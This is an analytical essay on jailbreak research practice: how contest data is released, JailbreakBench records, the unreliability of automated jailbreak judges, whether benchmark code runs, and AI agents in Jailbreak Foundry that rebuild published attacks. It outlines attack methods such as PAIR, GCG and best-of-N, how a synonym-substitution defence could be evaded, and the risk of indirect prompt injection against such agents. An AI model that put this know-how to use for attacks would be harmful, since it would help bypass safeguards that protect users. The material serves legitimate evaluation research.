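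Gray Swan publishes far less. The paper on the 2025 challenge describes a set of 4,700 selected attacks and a plan to release the test cases, with a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues list the attack data as unreleased in the 2026 revision of their paper.

For the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues published the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but not the other attacks. None of the 95 worked on any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received everything. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model against 2,679 selected attacks.

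The transfer results help explain the choice. Gray Swan took 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen almost never worked on the Claude models. Publishing the strongest attacks would therefore have exposed nearly everyone's models. But the 95 published attacks are the least useful to researchers testing closed models.

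### Who owns an entry

The organiser of an attack contest decides what happens to contestants' work. Under Microsoft's rules for LLMail-Inject, contestants kept ownership of their emails but gave Microsoft an "irrevocable, royalty-free, worldwide right and license" to use them, including commercially and in a public dataset. Microsoft also disclaimed responsibility for what visitors to a public website might do with an entry. Contestants accepted these terms when they signed up, and Microsoft later published the data under the MIT licence.

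Contestants can't withdraw an entry under terms like these. The rules promised no credit beyond what they set out, though several prize-winners became co-authors of the paper. HackAPrompt's organisers also listed winners as authors. Authorship may be worth more than the prize money to a student or an independent researcher.

Entries can reveal things about the people who wrote them. The LLMail-Inject data has team numbers that don't identify anyone, and HackAPrompt's playground prompts are anonymous. The player numbers and times in Tensor Trust are useful for research, but they link everything one player wrote. If a player typed something personal into one attack, the rest of their record could be easier to trace to them.

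### Sponsors

Most large competitions depend on sponsors to pay for prizes and for running live models. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored both Gray Swan contests. Anthropic proposed the second one, and people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. All three companies had models in the contest, and Anthropic's did best.

There is no sign that this affected the scores. Each contestant saw the models under random names, which made it hard to go easy on one company. Most models also faced similar numbers of attackers. But outsiders can't recount the results while most of the attacks stay private, so they have to rely on Gray Swan and the two government institutes that hold the full data.

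The organisers also asked providers to turn off the extra filters that normally sit around some of the models, so the tests did not always measure a company's finished product. A product with those filters might do better than the model did in the tests.

The text classifier, a Microsoft product, was the weakest of the detection defences in Microsoft's own contest. The data is public, so anyone can confirm this.

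### A wider audience

People also learn how to attack from public sites. Toyer and colleagues tracked strategies in Tensor Trust week by week and found that they spread as players studied successful attacks on their own accounts and tried the useful parts on other players. A few of these strategies then made it easier to attack real applications that were quite different from the game.

Publicity can also make an attack less useful, because developers see it. Jailbreak Chat was a website where people shared jailbreak prompts. Chao and colleagues tested its most popular template, which worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was well known. But it also failed on Llama-2, so its popularity may not fully explain the failures.

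Competition organisers can reduce the risk by choosing harmless goals. The successful outputs available to download from HackAPrompt, for example, are thousands of copies of a harmless phrase. The prompts are more of a concern because an attacker could replace the phrase with a harmful request. Schulhoff and colleagues make this point to explain why the contest is relevant to real attacks.

### When a site closes

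Chao and colleagues cite the loss of crowd-sourced jailbreak websites as one reason to store prompts in a repository. Their example is Jailbreak Chat, which they last visited on 20 February 2024, according to their reference list. The site's best-known template survives in JailbreakBench's collection, but any votes, comments or rejected versions on such a site would be lost unless someone had copied them.

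How long a site lasts depends partly on what it has to do. JailbreakBench's leaderboard is a set of fixed pages on GitHub's servers, which costs little to keep online. EasyJailbreak's demonstration has its own web address, which somebody has to keep renewing. Tensor Trust is harder to preserve because every move in the game is a query to an OpenAI model, and somebody has to pay for those queries. If OpenAI withdrew the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, players could no longer use the old attacks against the model they were written for.

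Competitions are meant to end, so it matters where their data goes afterwards. The prompts from HackAPrompt and from Microsoft's contest are both on Hugging Face, though Microsoft says its dataset will get only "limited maintenance" and no major updates. Microsoft also put the contest's code on GitHub, so another group could run it again with newer models.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date as attackers and developers adapt. Gray Swan plans to keep running contests and to update its results every quarter, which would keep the results current for as long as sponsors continue to pay. If they stopped, the public would have only the testing software and 95 attacks, and Gray Swan, the companies and the two governments would keep the rest.

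## What can others do with released prompts, responses and scores?

JailbreakBench keeps the records behind its public leaderboard in a GitHub repository, and other researchers can load them with one line of Python. Each record covers one attack on one model for one harmful request. Chao and colleagues' paper includes a sample from PAIR's attack on the open model Vicuna-13B.

| Field | In the sample record |
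|---|---|
| Goal | a request for a phishing email |
| Category | privacy |
| Prompt | the text that PAIR sent to Vicuna |
| Response | Vicuna's answer |
| Number of queries | 30 in total, 5 to the first success |
| Tokens (pieces of text) | 3,564 in prompts, 3,729 in responses |
| Verdict | jailbroken |

### What each field is for

The goal is the request before the attack changes it. Without it, another researcher can't try a different attack on the same request, and a judge can't score the answer.

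The goals are divided into ten categories of ten, so a researcher can see which topics a model handles badly. The separate list of goals also gives the source of each one. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of all the goals, but on 83% of those from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and 58% of those written for JailbreakBench. A team that used only the AdvBench goals would have reported a higher success rate. Chao and colleagues think the gap probably reflects the mix of topics in each source.

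A researcher who has the prompt can repeat the test on the same model or try the prompt on another. JailbreakBench fixes the other settings that affect an answer, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt should get the same answer. Running Vicuna through a cloud service instead of locally still changes the attack success rate, by at most one to three percentage points.

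If a developer trains a defence on the stored prompts, those prompts are no longer a fair test of it, because the defence may have learned to recognise them without getting better at stopping others.

A researcher who has the response can score the attack again without running any model. But JailbreakBench stops each answer at 150 tokens by default, or roughly 100 words, so researchers can't tell from the record whether an answer would have become useful to a criminal later on.

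Others can use the query and token counts to compare the resources that attacks need. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of goals with an average of 34 queries. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to search for text to add to a request, succeeded on 80% but used about 256,000 queries, roughly 7,500 times as many.

Query counts also matter because an attack with more tries succeeds more often. If each try has a probability *p* of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. PAIR's settings in JailbreakBench allowed up to 90 queries per goal, although its tries aren't independent, because each new prompt builds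 on the answers to earlier ones.

The verdict field contains the result from JailbreakBench's own judge. Other researchers have more reason to doubt it than any other field, and JailbreakBench includes the goal and response so they can check the verdict.

### Who has used the records

Chao and colleagues list the papers that had used their material within two months of its release. Two used the stored prompts and responses, one used the judge's instructions, and six used the list of goals. The team also mentions Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 models. By the team's own count, early users were more interested in the list of harmful requests than in what the attacks had produced.

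In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reused the responses by applying 22 automatic judges to 50 records that people had already labelled. They didn't have to attack a model or pay anyone to label the answers.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) drew on JailbreakBench and two other public sets to choose five goals for a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three sets went into the training data for the model that carried out the attacks, so published goals can help train an attacker as well as a defence. The test had only 15 conversations, too few to rank the three models. Owiredu-Ashley released the responses, the scores and the judges' reasons, so others can score the responses again. They can't repeat the attacks, because Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts.

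Researchers can easily overlook released data. The HarmBench team put its jailbreak prompts on Zenodo on 26 February 2024, some time after its paper came out, but the first version of the JailbreakBench paper still stated that HarmBench had no stored jailbreak prompts. Chao and colleagues later corrected the mistake in a footnote.

### Checking a results table

Readers can check some of a paper's figures without any records if the paper has a full table of results. Zhou and colleagues used EasyJailbreak to run 11 attacks on ten models, and their table gives all 110 scores. GPT-4's 11 scores add up to 364, an average of 33%, as the paper states. The average across all ten models is 63%, as in the results section, but the abstract and conclusion both give 60%.

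Two smaller errors are that the table gives GPT-3.5's average score as 57% instead of 57.6%, and the text gives the eight open models' average as 66% instead of 67%. None of the errors changes the paper's argument, but anyone quoting the overall rate should use 63%.

A reader can also use the table to see how much an average depends on the choice of attacks. Three of the 11 attacks disguise the request by putting it into code, a cipher or a language the model rarely saw in training. GPT-4 did badly against all three. Without them, its average falls from 33% to 19%.

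The paper calls its overall average a "breach probability", but a real attacker would start with the best attack, which worked on GPT-4 75% of the time, rather than choose one at random. They would then try the others on the requests where it failed. If all 11 attacks were tested on the same requests, the attacks together succeeded on between 75% and 100% of them. To find the exact figure, a reader would need each attack's verdict on each request.

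The table is even less useful when two papers disagree. Zhou and colleagues tested PAIR and GCG on three of the same models as Chao and colleagues, or close versions of them, and got very different results.

| Attack and model | ASR in EasyJailbreak | ASR in JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna-13B | 95% | 69% |
| PAIR on Llama-2-7B | 27% | 0% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 19% | 71% |
| GCG on Vicuna-13B | 94% | 80% |
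| GCG on Llama-2-7B | 46% | 3% |
| GCG on GPT-3.5 | 12% | 47% |

Chao and colleagues noted that their GCG scores were lower than those in earlier work, and attributed this mainly to harder requests and a more cautious judge. That could explain their lower scores on the two open models, but not their GPT-3.5 scores, which are much higher than EasyJailbreak's. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5 or set up the attacks differently.

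A reader can't choose between these explanations from two columns of percentages. With both sets of responses, the reader could score them all with one judge and see how much of the gap disappears. Any remaining gap would have to come mostly from the requests, the prompts or the models. Both teams released outputs from their experiments, so a reader could at least try this.

### One set of answers, many success rates

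Chao and colleagues collected 300 prompts and responses to choose a judge for JailbreakBench. Two hundred came from jailbreak attacks, and three experts labelled each of them as harmful or not. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority decided the rest. The team also included 100 harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, to catch judges that react to alarming words.

The last column below is worked out from the published error rates, which imply that about 110 of the 300 answers were harmful. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore report a 37% success rate.

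| Judge | Agreement with labels | Harmless answers counted as successes | Real successes missed | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |

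The rule-based judge in the first row counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on its list. Using it would give a success rate twice the true one. It agreed with the labels less often than a judge that called every answer harmless, which would have agreed 63% of the time. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that flags unsafe text, would give roughly half the true rate. The team chose Llama-3-70B as its judge, partly because GPT-4 costs more and OpenAI can change it.

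Phrase matching also did badly on the 400 labelled answers that Zhou and colleagues used to compare EasyJailbreak's evaluators. It was right 66.75% of the time, against 93.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The published error rates imply that people counted 196 successes and phrase matching counted 227, which gives ASRs of 49% and 57%. The ASRs alone don't show that a third of the individual verdicts were wrong, because phrase matching missed some real successes and counted some failures as successes, and these errors partly cancelled out.

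Ran and colleagues found an even wider spread in their 50 records, all of which came from GCG. People had labelled 31 of them (62%) as successes, but one list of refusal phrases would have given an ASR of 0% and another 98%. The first list probably failed because it includes an opening that models use when they agree to help, and GCG searches for text that makes a model begin its answer by agreeing.

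Llama Guard was the most accurate judge in that comparison, at 90%, but it reached only 72% in JailbreakBench's. The 50 records all came from one attack on one model, while JailbreakBench's examples were more varied, and the two teams may have given Llama Guard different instructions. Whatever the reason, researchers can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on a new set of answers as it was on an earlier one.

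The type of attack can matter as much as the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, then translates the answer back into English. Its ASR was the highest of the eight under phrase matching, at 96.0%, and the lowest under a judge based on the language model Qwen3, at 2.7%. Because the researchers had kept the final answers, they could read those from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back without answering it. Such an answer contains no refusal, so phrase matching counts it as a success.

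Nobody has independently checked the Qwen3 judge in this setting, so 2.7% may not be exactly right either. The 31 translations are better evidence, since anyone can read them and see they are harmless.

Stored responses also let researchers rescore their data with a different judge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies how much credit guardrails deserve for a model's refusals. The researchers first used one OpenAI model as the judge, then rescored all the data with a stronger one, without querying the tested models again. The measured effect kept the same direction in all ten comparisons where the scores left room for an effect. The researchers also had several more judges score part of the data. The absolute rates differed considerably between judges, which disagreed most about answers that contained a working program with the harmful part missing.

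### How reliable are the newer judges?

The studies from 2026 suggest that better models have not solved this problem. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, tests two recent judges. On two of the models, the success rates from these judges differed by about 30%.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reused 596 answers that people had labelled for HarmBench. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the successful attacks, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general language models flagged fewer harmless answers but missed far more successful attacks. The best of them found 65% and the worst found 6%.

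*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The team ran five attacks on four open models, and people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps this percentage with the one for harmless answers.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

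This result is compatible with JailbreakBench's 90.7% for Llama-3-70B, which is closer to a judge's accuracy on an ordinary mixture of answers. In the later study, people labeled only answers that one judge had counted as successful jailbreaks, rightly or wrongly. That left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the study measured accuracy on the answers judges are most likely to get wrong.

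Those troublesome answers have a large effect on ASR because researchers normally count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the answers to it. One of the five attacks, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. With that many answers, even an accurate judge will probably flag a harmless one by mistake.

The researchers correct for answers wrongly flagged as harmful by multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If an attack has an ASR of 80% and only a quarter of the flagged answers are harmful, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, this correction moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. The correction is rough, and people have to label at least some of the answers, so it only works if somebody has kept the answers.

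Using several judges helps with some of these mistakes. *MT-JailBench* (2026), another test of multi-turn attacks, compared each attack's usual success rate with its rate when three judges all had to agree. The rates fell most for two attacks that normally came with lenient judges. But judges also share weaknesses. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the people.

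Even when all researchers use the same judge, differences in ASR can be misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows this with a short probability calculation. Suppose an attack truly works on 20% of requests to each of two models, and the judge catches 90% of the real successes on both. If the judge also flags 5% of the first model's harmless answers, the reported ASR is 22%. If the second model tends to ramble and the judge flags 25% of its harmless answers, the reported ASR is 38%. The second model looks much weaker, though the two are equally safe. The same error can affect a comparison of two attacks on one model, for example if one attack tends to produce garbled answers that confuse the judge.

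### The limits of replaying old prompts

Stored prompts become outdated faster than stored responses, because a researcher has to send the prompts to a model to learn anything new, and the model may have changed by then.

The GCG prompts in JailbreakBench mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 within months. They originally worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. On 5 June 2024, after the prompts had been released, Chao and colleagues tried them again and found that the success rate on the GPT models had dropped to about 5%. They think OpenAI had probably patched the models. Since GPT-4 was already at 4%, practically all of the drop must have been in GPT-3.5. A researcher who tried to reproduce the 47% that summer would have failed, even if the original result was correct.

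JailbreakBench now adds the date of each test to its leaderboard entries, so readers can at least tell how old a result is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models because companies often update or withdraw them without notice, whereas anyone can keep a copy of the exact version of an open model. The paper also reports that sending harmful text to closed models for judging often got accounts suspended.

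A replay can also miss failures that happen only some of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B in their original wording, without any attack. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the popular program they ran the model with, so the answers varied. The Qwen3 judge detected no successes when they sent each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when they sent each 100 times. After reading the answers informally themselves, they put that share at 42%. JailbreakBench uses a temperature of zero, which makes a test easy to repeat but would not reveal this kind of failure.

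Released prompts are most limited as a test of defences. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on undefended models and sent them to the same models with a defence added. This test is quick and takes little compute, but the attacks that produced the prompts weren't designed to get past the defence. Chao and colleagues therefore describe the result as a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate (ASR). If 24% of the old prompts still work, a determined attacker can succeed at least 24% of the time, and possibly far more often.

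Synonym substitution, one of the defences, gives each word of a prompt a 5% chance of being replaced with a synonym. Chao and colleagues found it "surprisingly effective", since no attack succeeded against it more than 24% of the time on any model. The success rate of one attack, which finds its prompts by random search, fell from 89% to 2% on Vicuna.

Random search tends to find prompts that depend on their exact wording, so changing a few words stops them working. An attacker who knew that the defence was synonym substitution could run the search again with the substitution switched on and keep only the prompts that still worked. The 2% is a fair measure of how well the old prompts work against this defence, but a researcher needs the code to run the attack again and find out how well new ones would work.

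## Does released code run, and can an attack be rebuilt without it?

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how often released code for attacks and benchmarks works, and whether that affects who uses it.

The team looked for every benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination, in which a language model makes false statements that sound right. The search covered the period from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 November 2024 and found 31 benchmarks. For comparison, the team took 382 other papers on the same problems from four GitHub reading lists.

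Of the 31 benchmark papers, 27 (87%) had a repository that anyone could open, compared with 168 of the 382 other papers (44%). Most papers that propose a new attack would fall among the 382, so a reader who wants to rerun a published attack will often find no code. Benchmark authors have more reason to publish theirs because other people need to download a benchmark to use it.

### How many benchmarks ran

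Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, separately tried to run each benchmark on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They followed the supplied instructions, ran the example scripts, and gave up on any repository that still didn't run after four hours of setup and repairs. When their results differed, the team recorded the better one. The evaluation took over 220 hours.

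Chu and colleagues found that only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. They describe this as a share of repositories, but the figure only fits as a share of papers, because 12 of the 31 papers is 39%, while 12 of the 27 repositories would be 44%.

The difference matters more for the paper's later claim that 61% of the repositories needed modifications before they would run. That figure includes four benchmarks with no repository, three whose repositories held no code, and three whose code never ran. Only the remaining nine ran after the testers repaired them. Of the 24 repositories that contained code, half ran as supplied.

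The counts below are worked out from the paper's percentages.

| Topic | Benchmarks | Had a repository | Ran | Ran without modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 31 | 27 | 21 | 12 |

Even testers with experience of this kind of code took about two hours on average to get from a fresh download to a finished example, including the example's running time. Every failure came from the setup. Packages were missing or incompatible, or a script looked for a folder that existed only on its author's machine.

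Better instructions would have prevented some of these problems. Five of the 31 papers (16%) had a repository with a flawless installation guide. Another four had a guide that worked but didn't give package versions, so it may stop working when the packages change. Fourteen had a guide with mistakes.

A benchmark passed this test if its example script finished. The testers did not check whether it gave the same results as the paper, which is a much harder test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, makes the same distinction between code that compiles and code that reproduces a paper's numbers. It reports that 83% of the work it covers came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds and records of each run that someone would need to check the results. (A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, so using the same seed repeats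 them.)

Code with a serious fault can also run without crashing or otherwise alerting the researcher. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes defects that "produce believable numbers" in an earlier benchmark for attacks on AI agents.

Chu and colleagues found no significant change over two years in how many benchmarks ran. But they had only two benchmarks from the first half of 2023 and three from the second half of 2024, so they could hardly have detected a modest improvement. Their sample also ends in November 2024. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then and could probably fix a wrong file path in a few minutes, so the same repositories may now take less work to run.

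The team did not try to run the code from the 382 other papers. That code scored slightly lower on average than the benchmarks' code in an automated check of coding style, 5.2 out of 10 against 5.9, and was updated less often. These differences are weak evidence about whether the code runs, but they give no reason to expect attack code to be more likely to run than benchmark code.

### Two repairs of one benchmark

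OpenAI publishes a Python library that programs use to send requests to its models. Version 1.0.0 replaced the commands in earlier versions, so a program written for the old commands fails if the installer fetches the new version.

Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used this library, and six of those had a problem with it. Four used the old commands without stating which version of the library to install. The other two mixed old and new commands, so they couldn't run properly with any single version.

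The two testers repaired these benchmarks in different ways. One rewrote the commands by following OpenAI's migration guide. The other wrote adapters to translate between the old commands and the new library, or changed parts of the library itself. Both got the code to run, but each ended up with a program slightly different from the published one. If they had been working on separate papers, both would have reported their results under the benchmark's name.

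Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the repairs changed any scores. They cite a user's report that two versions of the library gave very different answers to the same prompt with the same seed, which is suggestive but isn't an experiment.

A repair could still change the reported result. Suppose an attack works on 40 of 100 requests, but the connection fails on ten of them, including four that would have succeeded. If the repaired program retries those ten, it reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%. If it records empty answers instead and the judge counts them as refusals, the ASR is 36%. If the judge only looks for refusal phrases, it finds none in the empty answers and counts all ten as successes, so the ASR is 46%. Someone comparing these results would probably attribute the difference to the model.

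Benchmark authors can prevent the crash by pinning the library to one version. A minimum version, like the one EasyJailbreak sets, rules out the old library but wouldn't help if a future version changed the commands again. Authors can also supply a container, a file that holds the program and all the software it needs, but only one of the benchmarks came with a container. Even with both precautions, OpenAI can still change the model itself.

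### Which benchmarks researchers choose

If researchers avoided benchmarks with poor code, authors would have a reason to improve their code. Chu and colleagues looked for signs of such avoidance in citations per day, a measure of how many people use a benchmark. The measure is rough because a paper can cite a benchmark without running it.

Benchmarks with code that ran had more citations per day than benchmarks with no accessible code (p = 0.004). The same was true of benchmarks whose code ran without modification. Benchmarks whose code needed repairs didn't differ significantly from those without accessible code or from those that ran unmodified, so the study doesn't establish that researchers prefer working code to broken code.

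The authors' reputation had a clearer connection with citations. The team measured reputation by the highest h-index among a paper's authors. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Its correlation with citations per day was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Citations had no significant connection with coding style, how often the code was updated, the region the authors worked in, whether a company took part, or where the paper appeared.

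Chu and colleagues can't tell whether well-known researchers attract attention whatever they publish or design better benchmarks. But they found that benchmarks by prominent authors had no better code than the rest, so a researcher who picks a benchmark for a famous name has no reason to expect its code to be easier to use.

The team also surveyed 42 researchers, and 36 were content with code that ran after some debugging. But 32 said they would spend less than two hours checking whether a repository was usable if they didn't have to use it. Successful runs in the study took about two hours on average, so many of these researchers might have given up on a benchmark that the team eventually got to run.

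Chu and colleagues blame incentives. Reviewers judge the paper rather than the repository, and authors get credit for citations whether or not the code is good. The people who spend hours debugging it are often students and other early-career researchers, who have little say in how the field rewards work.

### Harmful answers without a warning

Only two of the repositories (6% of the 31 papers) included ethical guidance, such as a warning about harmful content or instructions for responsible use. None of the prompt injection repositories did. Most of the papers discuss these risks, but someone who finds a repository through a search engine may never read the paper.

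The study uses JailbreakBench as its example. JailbreakBench's public records contained 1,803 responses to jailbreaks, of which 940 (52%) were marked as successful. The responses included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, in plain text that anyone could read. The repository had an MIT licence but no warning. GitHub showed 68 stars (a kind of bookmark) and eight copies made by other users, but not how many people had read or downloaded the files.

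Chu and colleagues argue that repositories like this are in effect "open-source attack resources". That seems too strong for JailbreakBench's responses. Their paper calls the responses complete, but JailbreakBench cuts each one off at about 100 words by default, so many probably stop partway through. A warning would mostly help honest users, for example by reminding a student not to copy the file into a public project. It wouldn't deter somebody looking for a phishing email. Only access controls would keep that person out, and Chu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark authors includes warnings and guidelines but not access controls.

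### Attacks rebuilt by AI agents

*EasyJailbreak* (2024) describes rebuilding attacks without their original code as slow and error-prone. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to rebuild attacks without that code.

In their system, one agent reads the paper, and the authors' code if there is any, and writes a plan. A second agent turns the plan into a working module, and a third checks for mistakes. The system then runs the module, matching the paper's requests, model and judge as far as possible, and compares its attack success rate with the one in the paper.

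Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers dated between October 2023 and December 2025. They had official code for 22 of the attacks and only the paper for the other eight. Writing a module took 28.2 minutes on average, with a range of three to 96 minutes, not counting the final test.

On average, the rebuilt attacks had an attack success rate 0.26 percentage points higher than their papers reported. The average is small partly because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. One attack did 16 points worse than its paper reported and another did 20 points better. The study that rebuilt them gives the average gap, ignoring direction, as 5.7 points. Three of the gaps in its results table don't match the rates printed next to them, and correcting them raises the average to 5.9.

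The team also made extra repairs only when a module scored too low. If it scored more than 10 points below the paper's result, a more thorough agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. Six attacks went through this extra repair, and five improved. Attacks that scored 10 or 20 points too high were not re-examined this way, although they were just as far from the published results. Without the extra repairs, the average would have been between one and two points below the papers' results instead of slightly above them.

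An overshoot can mean that the agents changed the attack. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gain to their version retrying more after failures, which made the attack more effective but less faithful to the published method.

### Rebuilding from the paper alone

The averages below are worked out from the paper's results for each attack, with the three gaps corrected.

| Source | Attacks | ASR in the papers | ASR when rebuilt | Average gap (points) | Average gap ignoring direction (points) |
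|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and official code | 22 | 81.8% | 83.8% | +1.97 | 6.2 |
| Paper alone | 8 | 90.0% | 85.6% | −4.45 | 5.2 |
| All | 30 | 84.0% | 84.3% | +0.26 | 5.9 |

The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone worked 86% of the time on average. Six of them succeeded less often than their papers reported, the worst by 11.8 points, and the other two did slightly better. A shortfall of 4 or 5 points would matter little to someone who wanted to misuse the attack.

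For three of the eight attacks, the original paper used human judges, while Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o. Judges often disagree, so part of the gap for those three may come from the change of judge rather than the code.

Two programs can also have the same ASR and work differently. To check for this, the team ran or inspected two of the rebuilt attacks case by case against the originals, and compared the code of four more with the authors' repositories. All six passed, and the four in the code review scored from 12 to 16 out of 16. But these attacks all had official code. For the eight without it, there was no original program to compare, so the main outside evidence that the agents built the right attack is that it succeeded about as often as the original.

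Fang and colleagues also tested more directly how much official code helps by rebuilding each of five attacks with and without it. The average ASR was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

Having the code raised the attack success rate by about 5 points for two of the five attacks, about 10 for a third, and 34.8 and 48.6 for the other two. The attack that gained most was the longest of the rebuilt attacks, at 1,385 lines. It worked every time when the agents had the authors' code, but about half the time when they had only the paper.

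Fang and colleagues think the code mostly supplied small details that the papers left out, such as default settings, exact message formats and what to do after a failed attempt. An elaborate attack has more of these details to get wrong. The agents read the released code without running it, so even a repository that crashes might be useful to them, though all the repositories in this study worked.

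The test probably overstates how much code helps in general. The team chose the five attacks partly because they included the largest gains over the original papers, and two of the five are versions of the same method. The results for the eight attacks that never had official code may understate how much code helps, because their modules were fairly short (159 to 499 lines) and simple methods are easier to rebuild from a description.

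### Does withholding code still protect anyone?

In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fang and colleagues call rebuilding an attack from its paper alone "still viable". Their results support that for some attacks. Even if agents can do it in half an hour, the results don't show that withholding code or other material has stopped working.

The main problem with that conclusion is that the agents had much more than a general description. Many jailbreaks depend on a template, and many papers print the full template, often in an appendix. The planning agent had instructions to read every appendix and copy the templates word for word. An author who publishes the template but not the code withholds very little of the attack.

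Much of the code in a typical repository is for loading the requests, sending them to a model, saving the answers and calculating the scores, not for the attack itself. In one repository that Fang and colleagues used, the attack took up 18 of the 536 lines of code. Their shared library already handled the other tasks, so the agents only had to write the part that was specific to each paper. The modules for the 22 attacks with official code came to 9,549 lines in total, compared with 22,714 in the original repositories.

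To find out whether withholding the method protects anyone, researchers would have to give the agents papers with the templates also removed. *Jailbreak Foundry* doesn't include such a test. The agents might write templates that work equally well, since language models are good at producing variations on an idea, but they might fail completely if an attack depends on wording that took months to find.

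The choice of papers also limits the conclusion. Fang and colleagues included only attacks whose papers reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. They left out attacks that use images and attacks that need access to a model's internal calculations, such as GCG. Rebuilding one of those would require different software, and the 28-minute average doesn't show how long that would take.

Another limit is that nearly all of the comparisons with the original papers used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. When the team ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge, the average ASR was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Many of the rebuilt attacks would therefore be of little use against a newer model. Six never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94% of the time. The original code would presumably run into the same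 defences, so the lower rates reflect the limits of the attacks more than a benefit of withholding anything.

AI companies could also try to stop their models from helping to rebuild attacks. The agents in this study ran on commercial models, with Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the programmer and GPT-5.1 Codex as the checker. If the companies had trained these models to refuse, the team would have needed others.

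Fang and colleagues replaced the commercial model in each of the three roles in turn with Kimi K2.5, an open model, and tested this on three attacks. With Kimi as the planner for the longest attack, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 46%, far below the 94% achieved with no planner. But on a simple attack rebuilt from its paper alone, Kimi did about as well as the commercial models in every role. If commercial models refused to help, elaborate attacks would therefore be harder to rebuild, at least until open models improved, but simple ones would be little harder.

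These results suggest that the protection from withholding code depends on how complicated the attack is and how much of it is printed in the paper. For a short attack with a published template, withholding the code delays a capable person by perhaps an hour. For an elaborate attack, it may still halve the success rate of a rebuilt copy, as it did in the most extreme of the five cases. This protection will probably shrink as coding agents improve, and a determined person can already keep adjusting a weak copy until it works.

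The half-hour figure also excludes the time Fang and colleagues spent building the library, writing detailed instructions for the agents and setting up the tests. Someone starting from nothing would take far longer, but the team's code is available on GitHub, and PyPI's *Jailbreak Foundry* page describes the package as "An integrated framework for automatic LLM jailbreak techniques".

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may make misuse easier by reducing the work needed to run known attacks. In their slides, they describe it as a tool for researchers and authorised testers, and state that "we do not publish operational attack recipes". The distinction is a fine one, because the software is designed to turn published attacks into programs that run.

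People who use agents in this way are exposed to indirect prompt injection through the papers and repositories the agents read. An attacker could change the module the agent writes, or make the agent do something else on the user's machine. Fang and colleagues leave stronger protection against this to future work. For now, running the agent on a separate machine is a sensible precaution, as it is with attack libraries.

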